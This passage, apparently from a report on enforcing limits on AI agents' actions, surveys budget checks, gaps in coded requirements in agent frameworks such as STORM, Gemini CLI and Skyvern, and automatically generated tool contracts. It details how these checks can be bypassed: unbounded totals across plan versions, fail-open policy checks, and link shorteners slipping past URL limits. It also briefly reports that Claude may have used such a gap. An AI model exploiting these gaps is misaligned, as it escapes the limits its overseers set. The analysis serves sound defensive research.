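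The budget counts the charges in the plan, not the money paid. If the refund service mistakenly paid $150 for a planned $100 refund, the system would still record $100. Schrock says that a budget does not prove what was paid. The system also can't count payments made through another route.

The checks also miss totals across versions of a plan, because each new version starts with nothing counted against its budgets. Five versions in a row, each with a $500 budget, could spend $2,500 in total. Every version needs a new authorisation, so the person approving it could notice, but they would have to look up the earlier spending because the new plan doesn't carry it forward.

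### When the limit is missing or wrong

An agent can also cause harm that the checker observes but doesn't block, because no limit forbids it or the limit is too narrow. For example, Schneider's rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send one, including some that may be deep inside the system. Claude may have exploited a gap of this kind when it used link-shortening services, since a limit on web addresses must also cover short links that lead to those addresses.

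Weng and colleagues measured how common such gaps are across 2,699 requirements:

| Finding | Share of requirements |
|---|---|
| Fully met | 37% |
| Met only for some values, conditions or paths | 39% |
| Missing | 15% |
| Code allowed what the requirement forbids | 5% |
| Enforced too late or too weakly | 4% |

The programs enforced in code 78% of the constraints that the programmers wrote, and left the rest as requests in the prompt. But the programmers often wrote the wrong constraints or made them too narrow. Postconditions were the worst, with some gap in 72% of them. Many programs checked the format of the model's reply but not whether it made sense, for instance whether the tool it chose was available.

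One of the systems, STORM, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No." followed by a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a reply that starts with a lowercase "no", or a refusal to answer, counts as approval. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check in which a model compares a proposed action with a security policy. Five of the six paths through the code allow the action, including those for an empty reply and a failed request. EffectMatch, by contrast, rolls a change back when the evidence is missing. In Skyvern, the policy check correctly refused a click in every test, but the code that performed the click never read the decision.

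The researchers ruled out 83% of the gaps as harmless, for example because another check stopped the bad value or because nothing used it. They identified 114 gaps where enforcing the missing requirement would block or narrow an attack or a harmful error. These came from 60 underlying faults, 38 of which the researchers triggered. Patches that enforced the missing requirement stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases, and in 23 of them left no known way to bypass the patch.

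The percentages depend on what the researchers counted as a requirement. A language model drew up the list of requirements from descriptions of each call's purpose, and members of the team reviewed every item. Other reviewers might have chosen a somewhat different list, but even a better one seems unlikely to change the 37% enough to make it reassuring.

### Generating specifications automatically

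Software might be able to write the many limits that programmers leave out. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, used language models to work out what each of an agent's tools needs before it can run, what it produces and how risky it is. For example, a tool that updates a calendar needs an event's identifier, produces an updated event and is high-risk because it changes something outside the agent. The models used each tool's documentation and records of the state before and after it ran. The records can reveal effects that the documentation omits or describes vaguely.

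Babu and Iyer then used these contracts to decide which tools to show an agent at each step. On 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, agents succeeded 98.0% of the time with the generated contracts and 99.0% with correct ones, a difference of about one task. The agents saw one tool at a time instead of all 100, which cut the text they processed from an average of 26,172 tokens to 2,528.

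This is a good result for choosing tools, but it is weaker evidence about limiting their effects. The tools were synthetic, and the records came mostly from successful runs. Contracts also scored well for making the right tool available at the right moment. If the calendar tool also emailed everyone invited to the event, a contract that left out the emails could score just as well, because the agent doesn't need to know about them to choose the tool.

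The contracts can describe effects only in a fixed vocabulary written beforehand. If the vocabulary has no term for a notification, the software cannot list one as an effect. Even if the term exists, the method learns what a tool does, not what it should do. If a database trigger had added an unapproved notification every time a tool marked an invoice as paid, as it did for invoice 4711, the generated contract could list the notification as one of the tool's normal effects.
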